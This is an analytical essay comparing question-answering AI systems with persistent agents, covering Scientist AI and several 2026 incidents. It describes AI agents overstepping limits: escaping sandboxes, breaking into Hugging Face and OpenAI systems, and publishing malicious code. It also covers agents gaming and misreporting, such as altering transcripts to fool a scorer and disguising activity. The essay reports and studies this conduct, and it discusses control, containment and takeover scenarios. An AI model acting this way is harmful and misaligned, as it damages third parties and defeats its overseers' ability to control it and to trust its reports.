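An oracle is a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Karnofsky's tool has no goals, but an oracle may, so its designers also have to contain it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews ways to do this, including physical isolation and limits on which questions people may ask. It concludes that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges".

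In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI needs to be a single system. Drexler expects developers to build many services that each perform a bounded task, such as translation, and eventually services that develop new services. Together, these could do anything a general-purpose agent could. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and AI research could speed up without a system that rewrites itself. Drexler acknowledges that such services could still empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

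### How Scientist AI would work

The most detailed of these proposals is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The inference machine keeps nothing from one question to the next, so it cannot carry a plan between them.

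Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent but have no goals and very few affordances. Under Bengio and colleagues' account of agency, removing either goals or affordances should prevent most kinds of loss of control, but the design limits both in case one protection fails.

A system that learns to continue human text may learn to imitate the writers' lies and their desire to survive. Scientist AI would therefore treat most text as evidence of what somebody said. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. The system records that the company made the statement and separately estimates whether the product is safe.

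Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add a rule about training. No part of the process may reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The rule excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, and it also stops developers from choosing between versions by how well each one performed after release. Under certain assumptions, they prove that

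chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the data about equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. As a made-up example, if R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

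They expect R to be tiny because causing a disaster would take many coordinated underestimates of harm, which a random predictor would hardly ever produce. They expect C to be small because nothing in training favours those particular errors. But they do not measure either number for a real system, and they list requirements for processing the training data without giving a finished algorithm. Developers can therefore use the bound to see what they would have to establish, but it does not yet show that any system is safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reasonably describes Scientist AI as an architectural bet, in which growing capability goes into better explanations instead of open-ended agency.

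### Commercial pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools on both speed and intelligence. If a person's review takes half the time needed for a decision, making the AI infinitely fast only doubles the pace of decisions. Companies that want to go faster then have to remove the person. Agents can also learn better, because they can choose which data to study and which experiments to try. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

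Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by only answering. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. The proof is also about performance, not safety, since an agent that could hold back may still act when it should not.

The commercial argument has held up well, because downloads have shifted far towards tools that let agents act. The argument about learning is a weaker reason to abandon the answerer. AlphaGo learned by playing against itself in a simulated game, so it needed no access to the outside world. Developers could still deploy a system trained this way without tools. But such training rewards outcomes, which Scientist AI's designers want to avoid. If avoiding this makes their system much less capable, few companies will choose the system.

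Gwern's argument would fail if the pressure were weak or something opposed it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Buyers of AI might likewise prefer limited agency. Laws requiring human approval for certain decisions would also weaken the pressure, because a company could not gain an advantage by removing the person.

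Even if gwern is right about what people will build, that does not show that the answerer is dangerous while its restrictions last. An assessor can therefore give the answerer a low rating for access and persistence, but should review the rating whenever the operator adds a tool or memory.

### People who supply the missing properties

A system without agency can cause a catastrophe if a person supplies the goal, the persistence and the access. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own; people chose the target, planned the operation and got the program into place. In a passage that gwern quotes, Bostrom warns that an oracle would be "a source of immense power" for its operator, who might not use it for the common good.

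Repeated attempts raise these users' chances of success too. If each plan from the answerer has an independent 20% chance of working, someone who tries ten plans has an 89% chance that at least one works. A persistent user can therefore largely make up for the answerer's lack of persistence. But human effort is harder to scale than software, since one person can follow up only so many answers, while an operator can run thousands of copies of an agent.

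*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and including the result in the next question. A simple program could do all three steps, so the user would not have to do them by hand.

This objection shows that lacking goals does not by itself make a system safe. But not every capable system that only answers questions is dangerous, because the user still needs harmful intent and the means to act, and some plans need materials or skills that are hard to get. Effective access controls would also reduce the risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest that another copy of Scientist AI could check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the estimated probability of harm is too high. That might stop an ordinary user, but a malicious operator could switch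 the check off. The 2026 safety bound does not cover misuse or agents that people build around the predictor.

### Influence through answers

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a system that shows people plans is harder to make safe than it sounds. Programmers have to define which answer is best. If the system favours answers that lead to good results, it may give a user a false answer because believing it would lead the user to act well. If the system favours answers that leave the user with accurate beliefs, it may choose a prediction that comes true because the user believed it.

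People also cannot check every answer. Yudkowsky notes that the full reason for a chess computer's move may be a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If the answerer recommends a DNA sequence that it says will produce a cure for cancer, the user may have to trust that claim without being able to check it.

Even a system that only tries to be accurate can affect the outcomes it predicts. Suppose depositors trust the answerer's forecasts about their bank. If the answerer predicts that the bank will collapse, they withdraw their money and it collapses. If the answerer predicts that the bank will survive, they leave their money in and it survives. Both forecasts would be correct, so rewarding accuracy does not favor either one.

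*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes asking for a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw the answer. In that hypothetical case, depositors could not react to the forecast, so there would be no self-fulfilling predictions to choose between. But the forecast may no longer be accurate once people do see it.

These examples confirm that a system without tools still has influence, but they do not show that it will use it to pursue a goal. Drexler argues that a system can look for advice that would work well if followed, without also looking for ways to make people follow it, though competition may favour systems with more appealing messages. Developers could largely answer the worry about manipulation by showing that training never rewarded the system for its effects on readers. They could not show this for chatbots trained on people's ratings. Independent checks on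 important answers would also help, and would catch unintentional mistakes too.

### Whether capability brings the other properties with it

Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect the answerer to stay passive, since they think highly capable systems come to pursue goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on their book's companion site, cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But o1 already had a task and some access to a computer, so the case shows that a capable agent can extend its access, not that an answerer can become an agent.

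*Tools want to become agents* describes how asking a tool a question could lead people to run it as an agent. Suppose someone asks for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anyone else, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. The tool does not need a goal of becoming an agent to recommend this, but someone has to accept the recommendation. An operator can block this route by refusing all plans that give the system more access, although a competitor may accept such plans.

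In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky also argues that a powerful system needs goals even to decide how to think, because it has to search for useful knowledge and good answers. Karnofsky replies that modern software searches for answers all the time and still runs as a tool. Grace describes a system made of a huge number of reactions, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that could reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to do so or making itself more single-minded. It is unknown whether such a system could also do original science.

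An assessor should separate two claims in this dispute. The first is that greater capability changes a system's propensities, so that the answerer starts to pursue goals. The second is that greater capability gives it the means to pursue them. Even if the first claim is true, the answerer cannot give itself a network connection or a memory without a flaw in the software or a person's help.

Researchers could test the claim about propensities by giving a highly capable predictor tools in a sandbox and asking it questions that do not require them. The claim would be much weaker if the predictor stayed passive while outperforming current agents on hard problems, and stronger if such predictors began to use the tools unprompted as they became more capable. Today's leading models are poor test cases because developers have already used reinforcement learning to make them pursue tasks.

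### Which system is more dangerous for which kind of harm

The answerer is more dangerous when the main obstacle to causing harm is a lack of expertise, while the agent is more dangerous when the main obstacle is carrying out the necessary actions. The table assumes that both systems keep their initial restrictions and permissions.

| Kind of harm | More dangerous system | What could reverse the ranking |
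|---|---|---|
| Misuse that needs rare expertise, such as designing a weapon | Answerer | Reliable refusals and strict control over who can ask |
| Misuse that needs volume, such as sending fraudulent messages to thousands of people | Agent | Monitoring that stops it after a few attempts |
| Accidents, such as deleting records | Agent | Users who carry out the answerer's instructions without checking them |
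| Evading operators over weeks or months | Agent | Tools and memory for the answerer |
| Faulty advice that many people follow | Answerer | Independent checks on important answers |

The agent will probably cause more incidents, because it acts all day and makes more mistakes. Most of these incidents will be small, and the operator can learn from them. The answerer may cause no visible harm for years and then help someone do something far worse. If severe misuse is the main concern, a clean record should not reassure the operator. For loss of control, the agent deserves more attention now, even though its limited skill makes it likely to get caught.

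These rankings follow mostly from reasoning about how each kind of harm happens. Evidence from real systems is hard to interpret because two models usually differ in many ways at once. Running one model under two harnesses, as OpenAI has done, keeps capability much closer to constant.

A company with both systems would also have to decide how to connect them. It could use the answerer as a guardrail, which is one of the main purposes of Scientist AI. If the agent proposed to install a software patch, for example, the answerer would estimate the consequences before the harness allowed the installation. Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and the answerer easily meets that condition.

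If the company instead let the agent send its problems to the answerer and act on the replies, the agent would gain expert plans and keep its persistence and access. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns of this on a larger scale, suggesting that language models that are mostly harmless as tools could make future agents much more dangerous. An assessor should rate the connected pair as a single system with the answerer's capability and the agent's access.

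## Testing the judgement on the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents linked up into one system, although OpenAI had meant to run each one alone. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research) published an independent one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

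Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Their message counts are more reliable than their findings about motives, because the counts come from stored data while the findings rest largely on Sol's reading of the transcripts.

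### From notes in training to an attack

In May, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning. The agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credentials, so they could do this without breaking in. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw in Artifactory that let them use it to reach the internet.

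OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. An alert the next day led staff to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. Heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the flaw behind the administrator access, withdrew the shared credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the messages were.

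Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task requires an agent to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. That evening, an agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for help in the rebuilt service. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

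- **9 July:** Agents confirmed a way to calculate the flag for any task. They also took over a test environment that another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud service.
- **10 July:** An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, which were already exposed on the internet, and shared them.
- **11 July:** One agent obtained confidential files from a Hugging Face server, and another later ran commands on one. Hundreds of agents joined in.
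- **12 July:** Agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early that morning, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.
- **19 July:** Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. A security alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests.
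- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier, and informed Hugging Face.
- **29 July:** OpenAI shut down the last running version it had found from the main model's family.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. On 19 July, agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

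### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already calculate their flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without using the intended weakness.

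The agents set up large projects to get around this supposed check. Some built easier versions of the programs they were meant to attack, some tried to alter their transcripts, and some looked for ways to disrupt the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, because the agents hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. It considered the scorer the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records the main motive for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The two motives also overlap, because records of other attempts could reveal how the scorer worked.

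OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were guarding against. Any agent with a correct flag could have submitted it and received full marks, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. If they had known this, most would probably have submitted their flags and stopped. OpenAI would have avoided the attack but recorded false scores, possibly without noticing.

### Rating the system on each property

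The table compares two sets of ratings for the main model's agents. The first is what an assessor might have given on 7 July using only OpenAI's plans for the test, and the second is based on the attack. Both sets are rough judgements that do not come from either report.

| Property | From the plans | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | High | High for breaking into computers, low for judgement |
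| Persistence | High | Very high |
| Tool use and access | Low | High |
| Self-improvement | Low | Moderate, through shared notes and tools |
| Feedback manipulation | Unknown | High |

The agents' technical capability was high. They found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and they went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Their judgement was much weaker. They spent days on a check that did not exist. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Earlier in the year, METR had found the same strong engineering and poor strategy in its study of four companies' agents.

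The agents were highly persistent, partly because OpenAI had trained the main model, a research prototype it never meant to release, to keep working for a long time. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Some agents had far more reasoning time than OpenAI's customers can use.

Difficulty also mattered, as the agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Many of the unsolved tasks may have had no honest solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The agents would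 therefore probably break rules less often in ordinary work than they did in the attack.

The message board also let the agents' projects outlast the agents. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. One could get permission for a risky experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", meaning it would almost certainly fail its own task, and it went ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents pursuing a goal for a long time will mainly try to keep themselves running.

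The rating for access changed most. On paper, the agents could do little except install packages. But every sandbox used the same package service, which let the agents communicate with each other and had its own internet connection. Once online, the agents could also use credentials that strangers had left exposed. Their listed permissions understated their access, as with the coding assistant whose single permission gave it free use of a developer's laptop. An assessor who compared the configuration with the service's logs in May could have found that the agents were able to reach each other and the internet.

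Whether the agents' pooled discoveries count as self-improvement depends on whether the assessor rates one agent or the whole group. No agent changed its own weights, and the reports do not describe any agent working on OpenAI's next model. An agent that read another's notes had received help. But the group was learning while in use, because its notes and tools improved from hour to hour. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

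Rating the group is more useful to an assessor because the agents pooled credentials and tools, which made the other ratings out of date. An agent that joined on 11 July could use credentials and tools that no agent had on 8 July. Discoveries may also have reached the main model through training. OpenAI trained it while the earlier message board existed, and sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended routes. This could have strengthened the model's habit of using such routes, even though no agent was trying to influence its training.

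The evidence on feedback manipulation comes from both training and the attack. In a review after the attack, OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both increased during training runs that contributed to the main model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It obtained the hidden original, copied it and earned a reward.

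During the attack, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries, which made it look as if an agent had run one command when it had run another. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, though larger ones might have been harder to detect. When the agents reasoned about these changes, they nearly always wrote about fooling the automatic scorer, not people.

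The two reports seem to disagree about how far this tampering reached. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts. However, Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader looking for cheating would have used transcripts like the ones they received.

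### Did persistence matter more than capability?

The main model supplied about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%, although OpenAI describes the main model as "comparable in scale" to Sol. If the two were about equally capable, the main model's training for persistence might explain the difference. Sol also seems to have had much of the necessary skill, since one of its agents reproduced an attack on Hugging Face's servers after other agents had developed it.

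This comparison has three weaknesses. "Scale" usually refers to a model's size or the computing power used to train it, and two models of the same scale can differ in skill. OpenAI called the main model "even more capable" than Sol in its July statement. The main model had also been trained to collaborate with other agents, which could explain its use of a message board at least as well as persistence could.

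The third weakness is that the shares do not show how likely a run of each model was to take part, because OpenAI has not published the number of runs it launched for each model. If it launched 19 runs of the main model for every run of Sol, a 95% share would mean that runs of the two models were equally likely to take part. If it launched equal numbers, a run of the main model was 19 times as likely to take part.

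The figures allow a rough comparison among agents that had already found the board. Wijk and colleagues identified 1,074 transcripts of such agents from the main model and 122 from Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers were Sol agents, about 30% of Sol's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% of the main model's. That is a real difference, but much smaller than the 19-to-1 ratio among the attackers. It could also have causes other than willingness to attack. For example, Sol's agents may have had smaller budgets or finished before the attack began.

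Better evidence comes from comparing agents that ran the same model, with the same training, but with different amounts of reasoning. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to find and use the board. But extra reasoning also makes a model better at solving problems, so this comparison does not fully separate persistence from capability either.

A clean test would compare two versions of one model, only one of them trained for persistence, using the same tasks, number of runs and reasoning budget. Until someone does this, the attack supports only the weaker claim that persistence made a highly capable model more dangerous. An equally persistent model that could not find flaws in the package service would probably have stayed in its sandbox, and a skilled model that gave up after an hour would have had little reason to look for them.

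### The same test under a production harness

After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the simple instructions it uses when testing research models with the harness and instructions it gives customers. With the customer version, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100.

This is strong evidence against assessing a model without its harness. The drop is larger than almost any difference in cheating that researchers have measured between models. The drop is in propensity, since changing the instructions does not remove a model's knowledge of how to break into a computer. But the comparison changed the software and the instructions together, so it is unclear which caused the drop.

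OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its report leaves out the baseline rate, the number of runs and the name of the model. OpenAI had also withdrawn the main model from research access, so it may have tested a different one. The report describes the production harness as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. A model that has learned about the attack might recognise this test and behave better.

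Even if the figure is right, an attack would not necessarily be a hundred times less likely. Suppose 10% of 20,000 agents, or 2,000, would compromise outside systems under the simple instructions. A hundredfold reduction would leave 20. A single agent started the July message board, so 20 could still begin something similar. But 20 agents could not do as much joint research as 1,200, and each would be less likely to meet others willing to help. The effect on the risk of a large attack therefore depends on how the remaining agents influence one another.

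### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems in 2026, and these cases help show which properties were essential. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after checking about 141,000 test runs. It later found a fourth, from January, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar or greater severity. In each case, the instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

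| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 1,200, working together | Seven separate runs, one agent in each |
| Length of runs | Several days for many agents | 10 to 34 hours |
| Internet access | Agents exploited a flaw to get it | A mistake left it open |
| Main aim | Fooling the scorer | Solving the assigned exercise |
| Concealment | Altered records and misleading labels | None found |

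In Anthropic's incidents, capability, persistence and access were enough for agents to do real damage without cooperating or manipulating their feedback. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The damage was still much more limited than in the attack on Hugging Face, as one might expect from agents working alone, but differences between the companies' models and tests may also explain some of the gap.

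In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The change followed experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had stopped by itself once it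 concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

None of these four cases involved concealment, but a separate test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at AISI did. The tester had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An agent in that test created fake identities to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to AISI's account in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). Because Mythos 5 hid nothing in one incident but disguised its activity in another, an assessor should not treat a lack of concealment as a fixed trait of a model.

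### Rare accident, warning or security failure

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. If this is right, removing any one of the three should make a repeat much less likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls the attack a "warning shot".

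The causes were less independent than "confluence" suggests. An impossible task gave a persistent agent a reason to keep searching, and the search led it to the message board. The behaviour that led to the attack was also not rare, though attacks on this scale may be. Agents had been exchanging messages since May, and they rebuilt the board within days of OpenAI erasing it. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material left over from the earlier break-ins and used it to regain administrator access. Techdirt also describes OpenAI agents using an old German-language wiki as a message board.

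Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the independent report, gave a much more alarming interpretation in a personal essay. Cotra wrote that the attack was more than halfway from the simple reward hacks known six months earlier to an AI takeover. Cotra expects that within about six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. The deployment could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research.

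The attack gives this warning some support. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in, although many wrote that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. After regaining internet access, the agents operated for 11 days before OpenAI recognised that something was wrong.

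But the agents had a narrow aim and made little effort to hide from people. Their activity fell sharply when many runs stopped on 12 July, and there is no sign that they had planned for this. Keeping a deployment hidden for months would take the stealth and strategic judgement they lacked. Cotra acknowledges they were not trying hard to be stealthy, but thinks they easily could have been if they had wanted to fool people instead of the scorer, though nobody has tested this. "More than halfway" is also a personal impression, since there is no agreed scale for the distance to a takeover.

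Others see the attack mainly as a failure of ordinary security. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos calls the breach more of a containment story than an attacker story, and argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Techdirt objects that calling software "rogue" unhelpfully treats it as a person and obscures more important issues. The timeline supports both views. OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials, connected their sandboxes to a service with internet access, and let a test continue after an alert had exposed the message board.

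Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack, but poor isolation does not explain why so many agents looked for a way out or helped others to use one. Anthropic began with an explanation much like McKerchar's and gave up part of it after testing the models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rates on real systems could be lower. Still, the results suggest that closing a gap in the network would remove the opportunity for such an attack but leave some of the models' tendency to attempt one.

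## Deciding which property to limit

Someone who judges a system too dangerous to release as it is must decide what to change. In the earlier scoring example, cutting tool use for system B, the weaker but persistent system, lowered the product of its ratings far more than their sum.

The rules also differ on which property to limit. Suppose the operator can lower any one of B's ratings by 0.3. The sum falls from 3.2 to 2.9 whichever one the operator picks. The product falls by three quarters for self-improvement, by half for capability or feedback manipulation, and by three eighths for persistence or tool use. A fixed cut always shrinks the product most when it is taken from the lowest rating, even if the most likely harm doesn't involve that property.

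It is safer to start with the worst route to harm, limit a property that route requires, and then check which route is now the worst. If B loses its permission to delete, it can no longer wipe a shared archive directly, but it can still send fraudulent messages.

Several limits may work equally well on the same route. In the earlier example, an agent that made 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, had a 63% chance of finding a way past the operator's controls. Halving the number of attempts cuts that to about 39%, and so does halving the chance per attempt by closing some of the gaps in the controls. The choice between limiting persistence and limiting access then depends on the drawbacks of each limit and whether it would keep working.

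### What each limit costs and how well it holds

| Property | Possible limit | Usefulness lost | How well it holds | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Use a weaker model, or delay training a stronger one | High, on every hard task | Fairly well, though a better harness can raise performance | Developer, or an operator choosing a model |
| Persistence | Cap the length of runs and clear the memory | High for long jobs, low for short ones | Well, unless notes or other agents carry the work on | Operator |
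| Tool use and access | Withhold credentials, tools and network connections | Often low, if the task does not need them | Well at first, less well as models get better at finding gaps | Operator, and the services the agent contacts |
| Self-improvement | Freeze the agent's code, or require people to approve changes | Low for most users, high for AI developers | Well for one agent, poorly for a whole industry | Operator for one agent, developers or governments for research |
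| Feedback manipulation | Change the training, protect the grader, offer an honest way to give up | Usually low | Uncertain, because cheating may become harder to detect | Developer for training, operator for the rest |

Limiting capability usually sacrifices the most usefulness, because a weaker model is worse at everything and makes more mistakes. A cap on run length is easy to set, but it can fail, as it did in the July attack, when notes from finished runs stayed on the message board for others to use. Extra copies of an agent can also undo a cap, since two agents making 50 attempts each have the same chance of success as one making 100.

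The operator should limit B's access first. The *Loss of Control Playbook* recommends cutting permissions to the minimum a task needs, which the operator can do without retraining the model or understanding its motives. Protecting the grader and giving the agent a way to report an impossible task also take little effort. Scientist AI would go much further by leaving out goals as well as most access, but B's owner bought it to run errands for days at a time, which requires both.

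Access limits get weaker as models improve. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra calls an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and may still be inclined to look for holes. An operator who relies on isolation alone should therefore expect to keep strengthening it. A developer can also work on the model's propensity to look for holes, which an operator can't remove with access controls.

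### What current thresholds measure

Most rules for frontier models depend on capability, but one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) depends on a combination of properties. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge. The threshold applies only if this combination makes it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A highly capable model with no access would not meet this threshold. Two other thresholds concern help with chemical and biological weapons.

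A company can meet the policy's last threshold, which concerns automated research, in two ways. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or it could observe or expect a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in training resources each year, the doubled rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

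On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the doubling concerns the company's progress across models, which a risk profile of Mythos 5.2 alone would miss.

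Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold with ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and externally reviewed risk reports. These steps could make automated research safer, but none of them limits how much of the research Claude does.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists autonomous replication, sandbagging and bypassing safety mechanisms in a separate group, for which OpenAI was still developing tests. The 2025 version of the framework also puts long-range autonomy, its closest equivalent to persistence,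 in that group.

This left a gap in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack during an internal test. OpenAI had rated Sol High for cybersecurity, not Critical, so the framework did not require safeguards during its development. The first model OpenAI rated Critical was Astra, on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating therefore describes what Astra could do with access, not how much access it has.

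The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability levels, including levels for accelerating and automating AI research. It adds a level for instrumental reasoning, which a model reaches if it understands its situation well enough and is stealthy enough that, without extra safeguards, the company could not rule out the model undermining human control.

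The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers more of the five properties. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter asks developers to consider a model's capabilities, its propensities, such as a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and its affordances, such as access to tools. But developers must use capabilities to define the risk tiers that determine whether a model is acceptable, and may also use propensities.

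### Where a weaker persistent agent falls

System B, with the skill of a junior programmer, would probably fall below nearly all of these thresholds.

| Rule | What triggers it | Would B trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons | No |
| Anthropic, high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance, extensive access, autonomy and subterfuge together | Only in a setting such as a major AI company |
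| Anthropic, automated research | Replacing researchers, or doubling the rate of progress | No |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability in three fields | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Probably not |
| EU code | Systemic risk, usually presumed from training compute | Only if its underlying model qualifies |

In an ordinary office, B would fall below all the company thresholds, and below the EU's too if its model were small enough. This is partly deliberate, because the rules are meant for catastrophes, and B's likely harms, such as lost records and fraudulent messages, are matters for ordinary security and law.

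The omission is harder to defend when an operator runs thousands of copies. Thresholds for a single model can miss what a group achieves by sharing tools and credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Training compute is also a poor guide, because an operator can run a small model for months. Anthropic's combined threshold could be adapted to cover such a group, but it would have to account for the number of agents and include harms much less severe than a global catastrophe.

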